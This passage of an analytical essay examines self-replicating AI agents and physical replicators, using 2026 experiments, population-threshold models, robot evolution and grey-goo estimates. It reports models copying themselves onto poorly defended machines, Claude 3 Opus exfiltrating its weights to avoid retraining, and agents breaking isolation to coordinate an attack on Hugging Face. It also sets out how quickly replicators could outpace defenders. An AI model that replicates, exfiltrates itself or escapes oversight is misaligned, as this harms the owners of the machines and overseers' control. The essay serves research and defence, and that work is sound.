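The simulated boom therefore seems to assume that every replica is as capable as Opus 4.6. In the experiment, the copies Opus made were Qwen models, which would have continued at the lower rates. A population of Opus agents would need Opus's own weights, which Anthropic does not release.

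The simulator also assumes an unlimited supply of targets, all as weakly defended as the test machines. For these reasons, Palisade's researchers call the result an upper limit. If only one machine in a hundred were as easy to enter, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, even agents with Opus's success rate would need about 2.7 days to double in number.

The larger Qwen model needs a machine with the equivalent of two H100s, which are data-centre processors similar to the H200 that Hintze used. Few machines on the internet meet this requirement, and Air and colleagues think that finding suitable ones is probably the main obstacle to self-copying outside the laboratory. They also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A population that kept doubling every 53 minutes would double about 270 times in that period. There are not enough machines for that,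 so the population would run out of them long before a typical company noticed the intrusion.

The figure of 13,000 replicas also assumes that none are lost. In RepliBench, the AI Security Institute found that models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies on it and to keep their access. A replica that succeeds in 6 per cent of 45-minute attempts needs about twelve and a half hours, on average, to make its first copy. If it loses its machine before making that copy, it adds nothing to the population.

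### Small models on household devices

Cheap household devices are far more common than servers with H100s, and many are poorly protected. In their October 2026 post, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic combined several experiments with a forecast to examine whether AI could spread among these devices.

One experiment tested whether such devices can run a useful model. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that the team bought fifteen Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion weights among them. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day.

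A second experiment tested whether models could adapt to unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Mirai's operators had to do this kind of work by hand.

The third study tested whether models could spread across a simulated network of eight devices. The model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. La Nouvelle Tribune writes that no other open-weight model in the test did so. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* says that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence.

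The model on the TV boxes did not spread, and the models that spread did so on a simulated network. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and think small replicators may be possible soon after. They also expect agents to run on all kinds of hardware, some of it outside human control, though they say this goes beyond their experiments. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027. His estimate is within months of Anthropic's, which is close for a forecast of this kind.

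The predicted doubling time is uncertain. Digital Trends gives it as roughly a day, while Zhou and Freeman write "days" in their own summary. A population that doubles daily grows about 16,000-fold in two weeks, compared with about elevenfold if it doubles every four days.

That difference could determine whether defenders can keep up. La Nouvelle Tribune cites a measure against Mirai in which internet providers quarantined infected customers. Within 14 days, 92 per cent of the infections disappeared, compared with 74 per cent when customers weren't notified. At a steady rate of removal, quarantine would halve a population about every four days, so it could stop the slower replicator but not the faster one.

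The number of devices also limits the number of replicas. A recent botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes. At fifteen boxes per model, two million boxes could hold about 133,000 replicas. Starting from one replica, a population that doubled daily would reach that number in about 17 days.

### Whether inherited notes amount to evolution

Replicas with identical weights cannot evolve through their weights, but they can inherit other information. In the Anthropic test mentioned earlier, where success rose from 45 to 84 per cent over five generations, copies of Qwen3.5-9B read their predecessors' notes about getting a model running. The notes improved this step of replication but did not raise the success rate of the whole sequence by the same amount.

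Digital Trends compares this to the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The comparison is good because a note, unlike a mutation, records something its writer learned and expects to be useful. This is why five generations were enough for a large improvement, while Hintze's populations, which relied on random mutation, often needed far longer.

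By Lewontin's conditions, though, the experiment shows inheritance without natural selection. The offspring received their predecessors' notes, but there is no sign that lineages with better notes became more common by leaving more copies. Learning is enough to explain the result, since each generation began with more information than the last. To test for selection, researchers could give several lineages different notes, let them compete for the same devices and count each lineage's descendants.

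Selection would probably act on such notes at some point. A replica that can't get its model running has no offspring, so notes that help with this step should spread. Selection could also act on refusals. In Palisade's tests, the larger Qwen model refused in 62 per cent of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78 per cent against the third, although the weights were the same. How a model responds depends partly on the text it reads. If replicas could rewrite the instructions they pass on, those whose wording led to fewer refusals would leave more copies, whether or not any of them intended this.

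Lewontin's conditions do not require the inherited difference to be in the weights. Bailey, the Mirai researcher, set a higher standard when he told Engadget that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to change as some worms do, and that the notes were the closest Anthropic came to this. But notes can affect what an agent tries to do as well as how well it does it, so van Hateren's argument that assigned goals drift towards reproduction could apply to a population whose weights never change.

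A model can follow instructions in notes, but notes cannot give it abilities that its weights do not support. Notes can also pass between unrelated agents, which genes rarely do in animals. Digital Trends mentions that earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents left notes for one another while breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If all replicas can read the best notes, the whole population improves together and lineages have less of an advantage over one another. That would weaken selection but might speed up growth.

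### Copying on instruction

Van Hateren's first condition is that agents reproduce autonomously, and the agents in both studies did so because researchers told them to. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but that there is not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

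Air and colleagues cite other experiments in which models did try to copy themselves. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to do so under operational pressure when they had access to a group of machines. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. These results show that models do not always need an explicit order to replicate, but the researchers had created the situations that led to the behaviour.

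A population of agents can boom even if none of them wants to reproduce. Once someone starts a replicator that copies its own instructions, every descendant receives the same order. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence says the realistic near-term worry is criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks. His argument concerns who would start a population and gives no reason to expect it to grow more slowly once started.

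### Large files and easy targets

Several experts doubt that the results apply well to real networks. One objection is that the larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and Watkins points out that copying it is very different from copying a small worm. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, one copy would take about 13 hours. Creating the 13,000 replicas in Palisade's simulator would have required transferring about 1.5 million gigabytes in half a day, which someone would probably notice.

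Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine on machines used for AI and that models of a given ability keep getting smaller. Their results support the second point, because the model with 27 billion weights did better than the one with 122 billion. Watkins's objection is strongest for the most capable models, which he says currently need too many resources to replicate.

The easy targets are a more serious problem, because real systems usually have several layers of defence and the test machines had none. Air and colleagues accept this, but answer that AI is also getting better at breaking in and that their main contribution concerns what happens afterwards. The study does focus on that later stage, so the 81 per cent is best read as the chance that Opus 4.6 can install a working model once entry is easy, not as a success rate for the internet.

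Bailey makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's test, where the devices were simulated and trivial to get into. Zhou and Freeman themselves call the result an upper bound. Bailey also objects to the word "self-replicating", because a model divided among many devices, unlike a worm, does not put a full copy of itself on each one.

A group of fifteen boxes could still count as a replicator if it caused another such group to form, but it would be fragile. Each box held a different part of the model, so without spare copies, losing one box would stop all fifteen. If each box had a 2 per cent chance of going offline on a given day, the group would have a 26 per cent chance of being interrupted that day. Reproduction would also require fifteen successful intrusions instead of one.

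Engadget also suggests that Anthropic may have published its warning as marketing, since AI companies benefit when their products seem powerful and Anthropic filed to go public soon afterwards. Canal thinks the companies more likely fear recklessness by their competitors. Outsiders can't check either motive, but the suspicion of marketing casts more doubt on the forecast than on the experiments, whose weaknesses Zhou and Freeman state openly. Canal and Bailey both expect self-replicating models to appear, though Bailey thinks their form and consequences are an open question.

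### What a million replicas would use

Neither study measured waste, but the hardware requirements allow a rough estimate of electricity use. A hypothetical population of one million replicas, each using one H100 processor at its maximum power of 700 watts, would draw 700 megawatts, or about 6 terawatt-hours (TWh) over a year. The International Energy Agency puts the electricity use of all data centres in 2025 at 485 TWh, so the replicas would use about 1.3 per cent as much.

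The larger Qwen model needs two H100s, which would double the estimate, and cooling would add to it. But not all of this electricity would be additional, because a replica may take over a processor that was already working for its owner. In that case, the main loss is the owner's work. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, so even the 13,000 replicas in the simulator would occupy hardware that rents for $65,000 to $104,000 an hour.

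Failed attempts also use resources. An agent that succeeds 6 per cent of the time fails about sixteen times for every copy it makes, and each attempt occupies the agent's own processors and part of someone else's machine. As in Tierra, selection might reduce this waste if failures slowed reproduction. But a replicator on stolen hardware does not pay for electricity, so selection would favour saving power only where that helped the replicator make more copies or avoid being noticed.

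## A threshold model of AI population growth

The doubling times calculated for Palisade's agents assume that each agent works alone, so its chance of success doesn't depend on how many others are running. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026), of Harvard University and NTT Research, modeled what could happen if agents helped one another. They found that a small population could die out while a larger population of the same agents grew. They call their model a toy theory and don't offer it as an exact forecast.

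### Agents that work alone

The model counts units, where a unit is one active AI system with the tools, memory and computing power it needs to help add further units. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. Copying a file or capturing a machine does not add a unit until a working system is running there. A population can grow by copying or by recruiting AI systems that are already running.

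Suppose that each unit makes its own attempt to add others, which takes an average time τ. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ units on average. During the same time, the population loses a fraction μ of its units, for example because someone shuts them down or their computing budget runs out. For a population of N units:

τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if the success rate q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it, regardless of the population's size. If κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, the break-even success rate is 20 per cent. Agents that succeed 10 per cent of the time would then die out, as would the agents in Palisade's tests that succeeded in 6 or 19 per cent of runs.

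### Agents that work together

In the collaborative version, all the units share one attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success allows every unit to add κ others, so the equation becomes:

τ · dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

Crawley and Tanaka derive p(N) by treating the attempt as a search through possible sequences of actions:

1. Each additional step in a sequence multiplies the number of possible sequences by a factor B, and so multiplies the work of searching them.
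2. Searching deeper turns some of the remaining failures into successes, at a constant rate ρ per step.
3. The units divide the search among themselves, so N units do N times as much useful work as one.

The probability of failure then falls as a power of the population size:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) · (N/N_ref)^(−β)

N_ref is the size of a tested population, and p_ref is its success rate. The collaboration gain β = ρ/ln B measures how much additional units help. Each doubling of the population multiplies the probability of failure by 2^(−β).

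The critical population size is the number of units at which p(N) reaches the break-even rate p_crit = μ/κ:

N_crit = N_ref · [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 0.10. The break-even rate is 0.20 and the collaboration gain is 0.035. The bracket is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and the exponent is 1/0.035, or about 28.6. This gives N_crit = 16 × 1.125^28.6, or about 463. The 16 agents could not sustain their population, but 500 of the same agents could.

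The next table applies their formula to other population sizes, again with κ = 1 and μ = 0.2.

| Units | Success rate of a joint attempt | What happens at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | Numbers halve in 7 attempts |
| 100 | 16% | Numbers halve in 16 attempts |
| 463 | 20% | Numbers stay constant |
| 1,000 | 22% | Numbers double in 33 attempts |
| 10,000 | 28% | Numbers double in 8 or 9 attempts |
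| 1,000,000 | 39% | Numbers double in about 4 attempts |

Growth speeds up as the population gets larger. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 units takes about 51 attempts, but going from 10,000 to 100,000 takes only 21. If an attempt lasts 45 minutes, these periods are about 38 and 16 hours. A population just above the threshold would hardly seem to be growing at first.

### The strong Allee effect

Ecologists call this kind of threshold in animal populations a strong Allee effect, after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, who studied how animals benefit from one another's presence. In an experiment published in 1932, Allee and E. S. Bowen put groups of ten goldfish in a litre of water containing poisonous colloidal silver. They put other goldfish alone in the same amount of the mixture.

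In *The Social Life of Animals* (1938), Allee reports that the 70 fish in groups survived for 507 minutes on average, compared with 182 minutes for the 70 single fish. (The book's table swaps these figures, but the text makes clear that the grouped fish lived longer.) Slime from the fish made much of the silver less toxic, so each group shared a dose that would easily have killed any one of them. The protection largely disappeared when a group of ten received ten times the dose of a single fish.

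All the goldfish eventually died, so the experiment shows a benefit to survival, not a threshold for population growth. *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* uses the term "component Allee effect" for a benefit to one part of fitness, such as survival. The effect is demographic if the growth rate of the whole population rises with its size. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed* calls a demographic effect strong only if growth becomes negative below some critical size. Allee's book describes an experiment closer to a strong effect, in which bacteria on a medium containing a poisonous dye grew steadily only when researchers started with thirty or more.

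Population size alone may not be enough to define a threshold. The St Matthew herd grew from 29 reindeer but later died out when it had 42, because those 42 could not breed. Crawley and Tanaka avoid this problem by assuming that the mix of different kinds of units stays the same as the population changes. That assumption might fail for a real population of agents if, for example, defenders removed the few units that coordinated the others.

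### Growth by recruitment

A population below a threshold of several hundred agents shrinks, so one that starts with a single agent can't normally grow past it. A population could pass the threshold only if someone started many agents at once, or if it recruited agents that were already running.

An incident in July 2026 shows how recruitment can work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a security test and meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research.

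More than 50 agents joined the shared message board within a few hours of the first message. More joined as OpenAI launched new batches of agents, and about 1,200 eventually took part. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended.

The group grew because agents that were already running found the board, so its growth did not depend on self-copying. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, which is the kind of benefit the model assumes. But the incident is not evidence of a population threshold, because the agents were trying to pass their test, not to increase their numbers, and OpenAI controlled how many were running.

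### How much collaboration helps

N_crit is extremely sensitive to the collaboration gain. The table keeps the other numbers from Crawley and Tanaka's example.

| Collaboration gain β | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| 0.010 | About 2 million |
| 0.025 | 1,780 |
| 0.035 | 463 |
| 0.070 | 86 |

Doubling the gain from 0.035 to 0.07 halves the exponent 1/β, so the multiplier falls from 28.9 to its square root, about 5.4. That gives the threshold of 86.

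Measurements do not narrow this range much. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, the gain was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. On a test of difficult web searches, it was between 0.113 and 0.328. Each fit uses only three points, and Crawley and Tanaka warn that many other curves would fit equally well but give very different results for larger populations.

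*Agensh* (2026) reports results for much larger groups working on software tasks. On the five hardest tasks, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.31 per cent with one agent to 28.78 per cent with 128. On a single task, it rose from 33.89 to 55.06 per cent with 1,024 agents. If these shares were success rates in Crawley and Tanaka's formula, the gains would be about 0.026 and 0.056. But passing more software tests is different from adding a working agent, so the shares don't measure p(N) directly.

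The formula assumes that the success rate p(N) approaches 100 per cent as N grows, so a threshold must exist whenever κ is larger than μ. Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the benefit of adding agents on harder problems often diminishes very quickly and may stop altogether. The model already includes diminishing returns, since a tenfold increase in numbers adds only about six or seven percentage points to the success rate in the example. But if success levelled off below 20 per cent, no population would be large enough to grow.

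Crawley and Tanaka examine this possibility in an appendix. If the useful work levels off on a scale of 1,500 agents, the threshold in their example rises from 463 to about 550. With a gain below about 0.026, every population shrinks, so there is no threshold. If the work instead declines beyond 1,500 agents because they get in one another's way, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

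Tanaka's own group has found such a decline in a game where each agent sees part of a national flag and the agents must agree on the country. According to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, 16 agents did best, and larger groups split into opposing camps. This result may have little bearing on a search for a way to add agents, because one agent can find a way without the others' agreement. A large population could also divide into separate groups or leave some agents idle, so crowding would not necessarily make it shrink.

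### What a success adds, and to whom

The model also assumes that each success adds more units when the population is larger. This is reasonable if the agents find a way in that all of them can use. It would be wrong if each success opened up a fixed amount of computing power, such as enough for 100 new units. At a success rate of 20 per cent, a population of 463 would gain an average of 20 units per attempt and lose 93. Larger populations would do even worse, so the threshold would disappear.

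All the units share one attempt, so they succeed or fail together. The equation follows the average outcome, but with κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, one success turns 1,000 units into 1,800 and one failure leaves 800. A population that starts at 1,000, more than twice the critical size, has a 39 per cent chance of failing in all of its first four attempts, which would leave about 410 units, below the threshold. A smaller population can also rise above the threshold by chance. N_crit is therefore the size at which the average trend changes direction, not a guarantee of safety or growth. Chance has less effect if each attempt changes the numbers less.

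### When places run out

A constant κ means that computing power and recruitable agents never become scarce, so growth above the threshold has no end. Crawley and Tanaka note that κ could depend on N, but they do not work out the consequences. A simple extension of their model is:

κ(N) = κ₀(1 − N/M)

M is the number of places where a unit could run, and κ₀ is the number of units that a success adds per existing unit when almost all places are free. The next table uses κ₀ = 1, μ = 0.2 and the example's other values.

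| Places available | Critical population size | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 463 | None |
| 1,000,000 | 465 | 462,000 |
| 100,000 | 479 | 36,100 |
| 10,000 | None, since every population shrinks | None |

At the ceiling, additions again equal losses. The population stops well short of filling every place because, as places run out, successes add too few units to make up for the losses. If there are only 10,000 places, they become scarce before there are enough agents to succeed often, so no population can grow.

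Yeast growing on sucrose behaves similarly. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* explains that the cells depend on substances their neighbours produce. Growth per cell is negative at low densities, where too few cells cooperate, and at high densities, where there isn't enough food.

In the extended model, a population that falls below the threshold dies out even with plenty of room to grow. Suppose 36,100 units occupy a network with 100,000 places. If defenders remove 97 per cent of them, the remaining 1,080 or so will grow back to the old level, but if defenders remove 99 per cent, the remaining 361 will on average die out without further action. The decline is slow at first because additions nearly balance losses just below the threshold, so removing more units would make a chance recovery less likely.

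If scarcity took effect with a delay, a boom could also overshoot the ceiling and crash below the threshold. *Population control methods in stochastic extinction and outbreak scenarios* describes populations that grow too large, collapse below the Allee threshold and die out. *Multiple attractors and long transients in spatially structured populations* (2020) notes that this can happen in models with separate generations but not in the corresponding models with continuous growth. It also finds that migration between two populations can save both when each would have died out alone. For agents, the equivalent of migration might be moving between networks.

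This explains how the boom van Hateren predicts could end in extinction, which his own argument did not. Evolution could produce the same result. If new units inherited different tendencies to cooperate, a unit that left the searching to others and spent its computing power on adding its own offspring could leave more descendants. As such units spread, joint attempts would succeed less often. Once the success rate fell below the level needed to replace losses, the population could disappear abruptly. This abrupt loss meets Gyllenberg and Parvinen's condition for evolutionary suicide.

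### When defenders react

A constant μ means that defenders remove the same share of units however many there are. In practice, they may respond to a boom by removing a larger share. In the example, the success rate is 23 per cent with 1,600 units and 29 per cent with 16,000. If defenders raised the loss per attempt from 20 to 30 per cent over that range, growth would stop before the population reached 16,000.

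Even a fixed improvement in defence raises the threshold substantially. In the original model, increasing μ from 0.20 to 0.25 raises it from 463 to about 2,930.

A critical population size can also arise without collaboration, if defenders become overloaded. Suppose that agents work alone, each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of adding one unit, and defenders can remove at most 100 units in the time an attempt takes. A population of 500 gains 50 units on average and could lose 100, but a population of 2,000 gains 200 and still loses at most 100. The threshold is 1,000, where the average gain equals the most that defenders can remove.

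EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* models the response in more detail, with separate values for the share of misbehaviour that people can detect and how quickly they correct it. Speed matters especially against replicators as fast as Slammer.

### Raising agent numbers gradually

Crawley and Tanaka conclude that testing a small group of agents cannot establish that a larger population is safe. They propose two safeguards:

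- **Population pacing:** developers raise the number of agents gradually and keep it below the estimated critical size.
- **Ecological red teaming:** researchers test populations of increasing size in controlled environments and measure how success changes with numbers. They also measure how many units a success can add and how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised ones.

Developers would have to repeat the estimate for each new generation of models, because more capable agents lower the threshold. If the 16 agents in the example succeeded 15 per cent of the time instead of 10, N_crit would fall from 463 to about 90.

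Nobody has yet measured such a threshold for AI agents, and Crawley and Tanaka say that their model does not establish whether current populations are near one. Researchers have measured threshold densities in many animal species, according to *Population Dynamics with Threshold Effects Give Rise to a Diverse Family*. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results on security-related tasks only for groups of up to 16.

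Closing that gap would take many tests. In the example, doubling the group from 16 to 32 agents raises the success rate only from 10 to about 12 per cent, and detecting that difference reliably would take more than 3,000 attempts at each size. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take only about 270 attempts at each size, because the success rate rises to 18 per cent. Small increases are safer but provide little evidence about how capability scales, so the larger comparisons would have to take place where the agents could not add units outside the test.

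## Machines that reproduce in the physical world

A program can spread to existing computers, but a machine that reproduces physically needs material to build each new body. Van Hateren's first condition therefore includes gathering materials and energy. In principle, some such machines could take both directly from living things.

### Evolving robots and the kill switch

Agoston Eiben, who warned about runaway evolution before van Hateren did, studies how to evolve robots. In *Evolution of Things* (2011), Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues proposed moving artificial evolution out of the computer and into physical objects. No central program would control when their robots or engineered organisms reproduced, so the population could grow or shrink. The researchers expected that it could be hard to keep the population from either dying out or exploding.

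Eiben and his co-authors define runaway evolution as uncontrolled population growth, possibly accompanied by new and unwanted features. One precaution is to run experiments in sealed laboratories, as researchers do with dangerous germs. That would not work for robot companions, waste-eating organisms or medical robots inside the body, because they have to operate among people. For these cases, Eiben's group wants a kill switch that lets human supervisors shut the whole system down. The group also suggests a "freeze switch" to stop further evolution but leave the existing machines running. Like the freezing in Hintze's experiments, this would not prevent a boom.

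A kill switch has to reach almost every member of the population. If it stopped 999 robots in every 1,000 and the rest could still reproduce, ten doublings would restore the old number.

In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) explain why self-reproducing robots would not need human-level intelligence to do serious harm. They have bodies, and many of them could work together, as ants and wasps do. The paper compares the danger to a plague of locusts, in which no single insect matters but the swarm can strip the crops from a vast area. Too many robots could similarly use up a region's space, energy or raw materials. Selection for a useful task could also produce robots that dismantle houses for the stone or cut up car tyres for the rubber.

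The comparison with locusts has a weakness. Locusts eat plants and breed without help, whereas a robot needs motors, batteries and computer chips. The main safeguard that Eiben and colleagues propose makes use of this difference by allowing reproduction only in a central facility, where it would work as follows:

1. Software produces a new digital design by mutating one parent's design or combining those of two parents.
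2. 3D printers make the body parts.
3. Robot arms add ready-made components, such as batteries and sensors, from a store.
4. The facility installs the control software and switches the new robot on.

The operators could reject a dangerous design before building it, test each new robot before releasing it, and limit the number built per day. A daily limit would also cap the population. If the facility built ten robots a day and each lasted 200 days on average, the population would level off at 2,000. Closing the facility would stop all reproduction, even if some robots did not respond to the kill switch. The operators could also design every robot to depend on an ingredient whose supply people control. The next section discusses whether selection could produce robots that evade such limits.

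### How much of a robot's reproduction is automatic

In 2011 Eiben and his co-authors described the self-replication of basic components as unsolved, "even in principle", because motors, gears and microelectronics are so complex. In 2021 there was still no 3D printer that could produce a complete working robot. One project had built robots from digital designs without human hands, but it used prefabricated components. A 2021 paper predicted that the first robots to reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously would probably arrive within a decade.

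A demonstration from October 2026 still depended heavily on people. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built identical modules, each with two motors, a battery, a small computer and magnets. Five modules form a robot called a seal. A human operator steered one seal to five spare modules in turn, and each attached magnetically. The spare modules then folded into a second seal, and a pre-programmed movement pulled the two robots apart. The new seal could turn when commanded.

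The process worked once for the seal and once for a simpler three-module robot. The operator decided where the parent went and judged by eye whether each module had attached. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether the offspring can reproduce, so the robot's fitness, in the sense used here, is unknown. Even if the offspring can reproduce, 100 spare modules would make only 20 new seals.

Automated robot design is further along, at least in simulation. In *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026), language models propose robot bodies and learn from how well earlier ones performed. None of the bodies was built, and the paper recommends that human engineers review any design before physical use. *Machine Zygote* (2026) studies an artificial agent that inherits its traits from two parents, but a physical version has not yet been built.

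### How fast nanoscale replicators could eat the biosphere

The engineer K. Eric Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that microscopic machines able to reproduce in the wild could reduce the biosphere to dust within days, which became known as the grey goo problem. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calculates how fast ecophagy, Freitas's term for consuming the environment, could happen. The machines are hypothetical, and Freitas considers it highly unlikely that anyone would create them by accident.

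Such machines would eat living things, which contain both the carbon and the energy they need. Carbon makes up about 23 per cent of living matter by weight but only 0.03 per cent of the Earth's crust, and most rock contains very little usable energy.

Freitas estimates that the smallest practical replicator, with two arms and a simple computer, would have about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. It might build a copy in about 100 seconds, while the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. The total mass of the replicators would then grow exponentially, with a growth rate r of 1 divided by the replication time, or 0.01 per second.

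The world's living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and contain enough carbon to make about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators. To reach that mass, a population starting from a single machine would have to grow by a factor of 7 × 10³², whose natural logarithm is about 76. Dividing 76 by the growth rate r, 0.01 per second, gives a time of 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

This calculation assumes that each part of a new machine starts working as soon as it is finished. If a machine has to be complete before it can help, the population needs 109 doublings of 100 seconds each, or about three hours.

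Distance and scarce elements would slow the process. Replicators carried by the wind at 10 metres per second would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point. Someone could shorten this to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites. Sulphur could also run short, because existing designs for nanoscale machinery contain far more of it than living things do. Waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. At that rate, consuming the biosphere would take three and a half days.

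### Waste heat and the chance of detection

Heat sets a stricter limit. Freitas assumes that building one kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules (MJ), roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. For a given rise in temperature, the last doubling must therefore take at least:

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

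E is the heat released in that doubling. The first term in the brackets is the heat that the Earth radiates at temperature T, where R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well its surface radiates, and σ is a physical constant. S is the heat arriving from the Sun. The table shows the results, including those for a process that releases only 0.1 MJ per kilogram, which is more efficient than any known design.

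| Rise in the Earth's mean temperature | Shortest last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Shortest last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 39 °C | 46 days | 1 hour |
| 92 °C, to the boiling point of water | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The limit would slow only the end of the boom. If warming were held to 19 °C and each kilogram of replicators took 100 MJ to build, they could grow at full speed until they weighed about 0.001 per cent as much as all living things. Starting from one machine, this would take less than two hours. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months, because the Earth could shed extra heat only at a fixed rate and each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. The fixed supply of processor time had a similar effect in Tierra.

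Replicators that reproduce fast produce heat that satellites can detect, while reproducing slowly gives defenders more time to find them. Freitas says that replicators would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the Earth by 4 °C, which he considers close to what climate monitoring would detect immediately. That figure appears to cover only the last doubling. By his rule that all the heat-limited doublings together take about twice as long as the last, the total would be over three years.

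But his figure for the heat is probably too high. His results imply that the last doubling releases 5 × 10²³ joules, but he estimates elsewhere that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³. Replicators could get extra energy from sunlight, but most of that would have warmed the Earth anyway. If the last doubling released only the energy in the remaining half of the biosphere, it could take about two months with the same 4 °C of warming, and all the heat-limited doublings together could take about four months. Defenders would still have time to respond, but much less than he suggests.

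Very slow replicators might not reduce the biosphere at all. Freitas estimates that plants and other organisms could replace between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year, so replicators would have to consume it faster than that to shrink the biosphere.

Another of his scenarios leaves far less time. He thinks it would be very difficult to build airborne replicators almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, but such machines could live on sunlight and gases from the air. Starting from one machine and spreading without delay, they would reach 1 per cent of the number needed to darken the sky after 1.85 days, and the full number three and a half hours later. Current instruments could detect the loss of sunlight at the 1 per cent level, though better dust monitors might give an earlier warning. Once the machines shaded one another, their growth would stop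 being exponential.

Freitas recommends an immediate international moratorium on building autonomous foraging replicators from non-biological hardware, but would allow software simulations. He also recommends constant infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface and a long-term programme to develop defences.

### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

People worried about grey goo partly because nanoscale manufacturing seemed to need replicators. A machine that places atoms one by one produces almost nothing, so a useful factory would need enormous numbers of them, and self-copying looked like the way to get them. Chris Phoenix and Drexler replied in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). Drexler summarises the paper in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) as saying that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture at this scale.

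Self-replicating machines could multiply exponentially and still be contained. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes a process in which tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces assemble more arms, doubling in number until the surfaces are full. The arms need finished parts, power and control signals from outside, so they can't multiply anywhere else, and cutting off any of these supplies would stop them.

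If Phoenix and Drexler are right, manufacturers have no good reason to build replicators that can live in the wild. This makes an accident much less likely, because a factory machine would lack most of what it needs to survive outside. But free-living replicators could still be possible, and someone who wanted to cause harm could try to build them. Freitas and Merkle think effective countermeasures are feasible but would take significant effort, and that trying to block all research in the field would mainly delay the defences.

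### Xenobots: clumps of frog cells that assemble more clumps

Xenobots are small clumps of living frog cells that swim by beating tiny hairs on their surface. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) put twelve of them in a dish with loose frog stem cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. The cells in each pile stuck together, and in about five days the larger piles became new xenobots that could swim. According to Smithsonian Magazine, these contained around 3,000 cells.

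The xenobots produced one new generation in four of five trials and two in the fifth. The offspring were smaller than their parents and built smaller piles, until the new clumps were too small to move. Reproduction then stopped, even though the researchers had moved each new generation to a dish with fresh cells. The lineages died out because the offspring were worse at reproducing than their parents, as in Hintze's longest line of descendants from a general language model.

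The team made the lineages last longer by using a supercomputer to find a better shape for the clumps, one with a single notch like Pac-Man's mouth. Clumps that the researchers built in this shape started a line that reached great-great-grandchildren, according to the University of Vermont.

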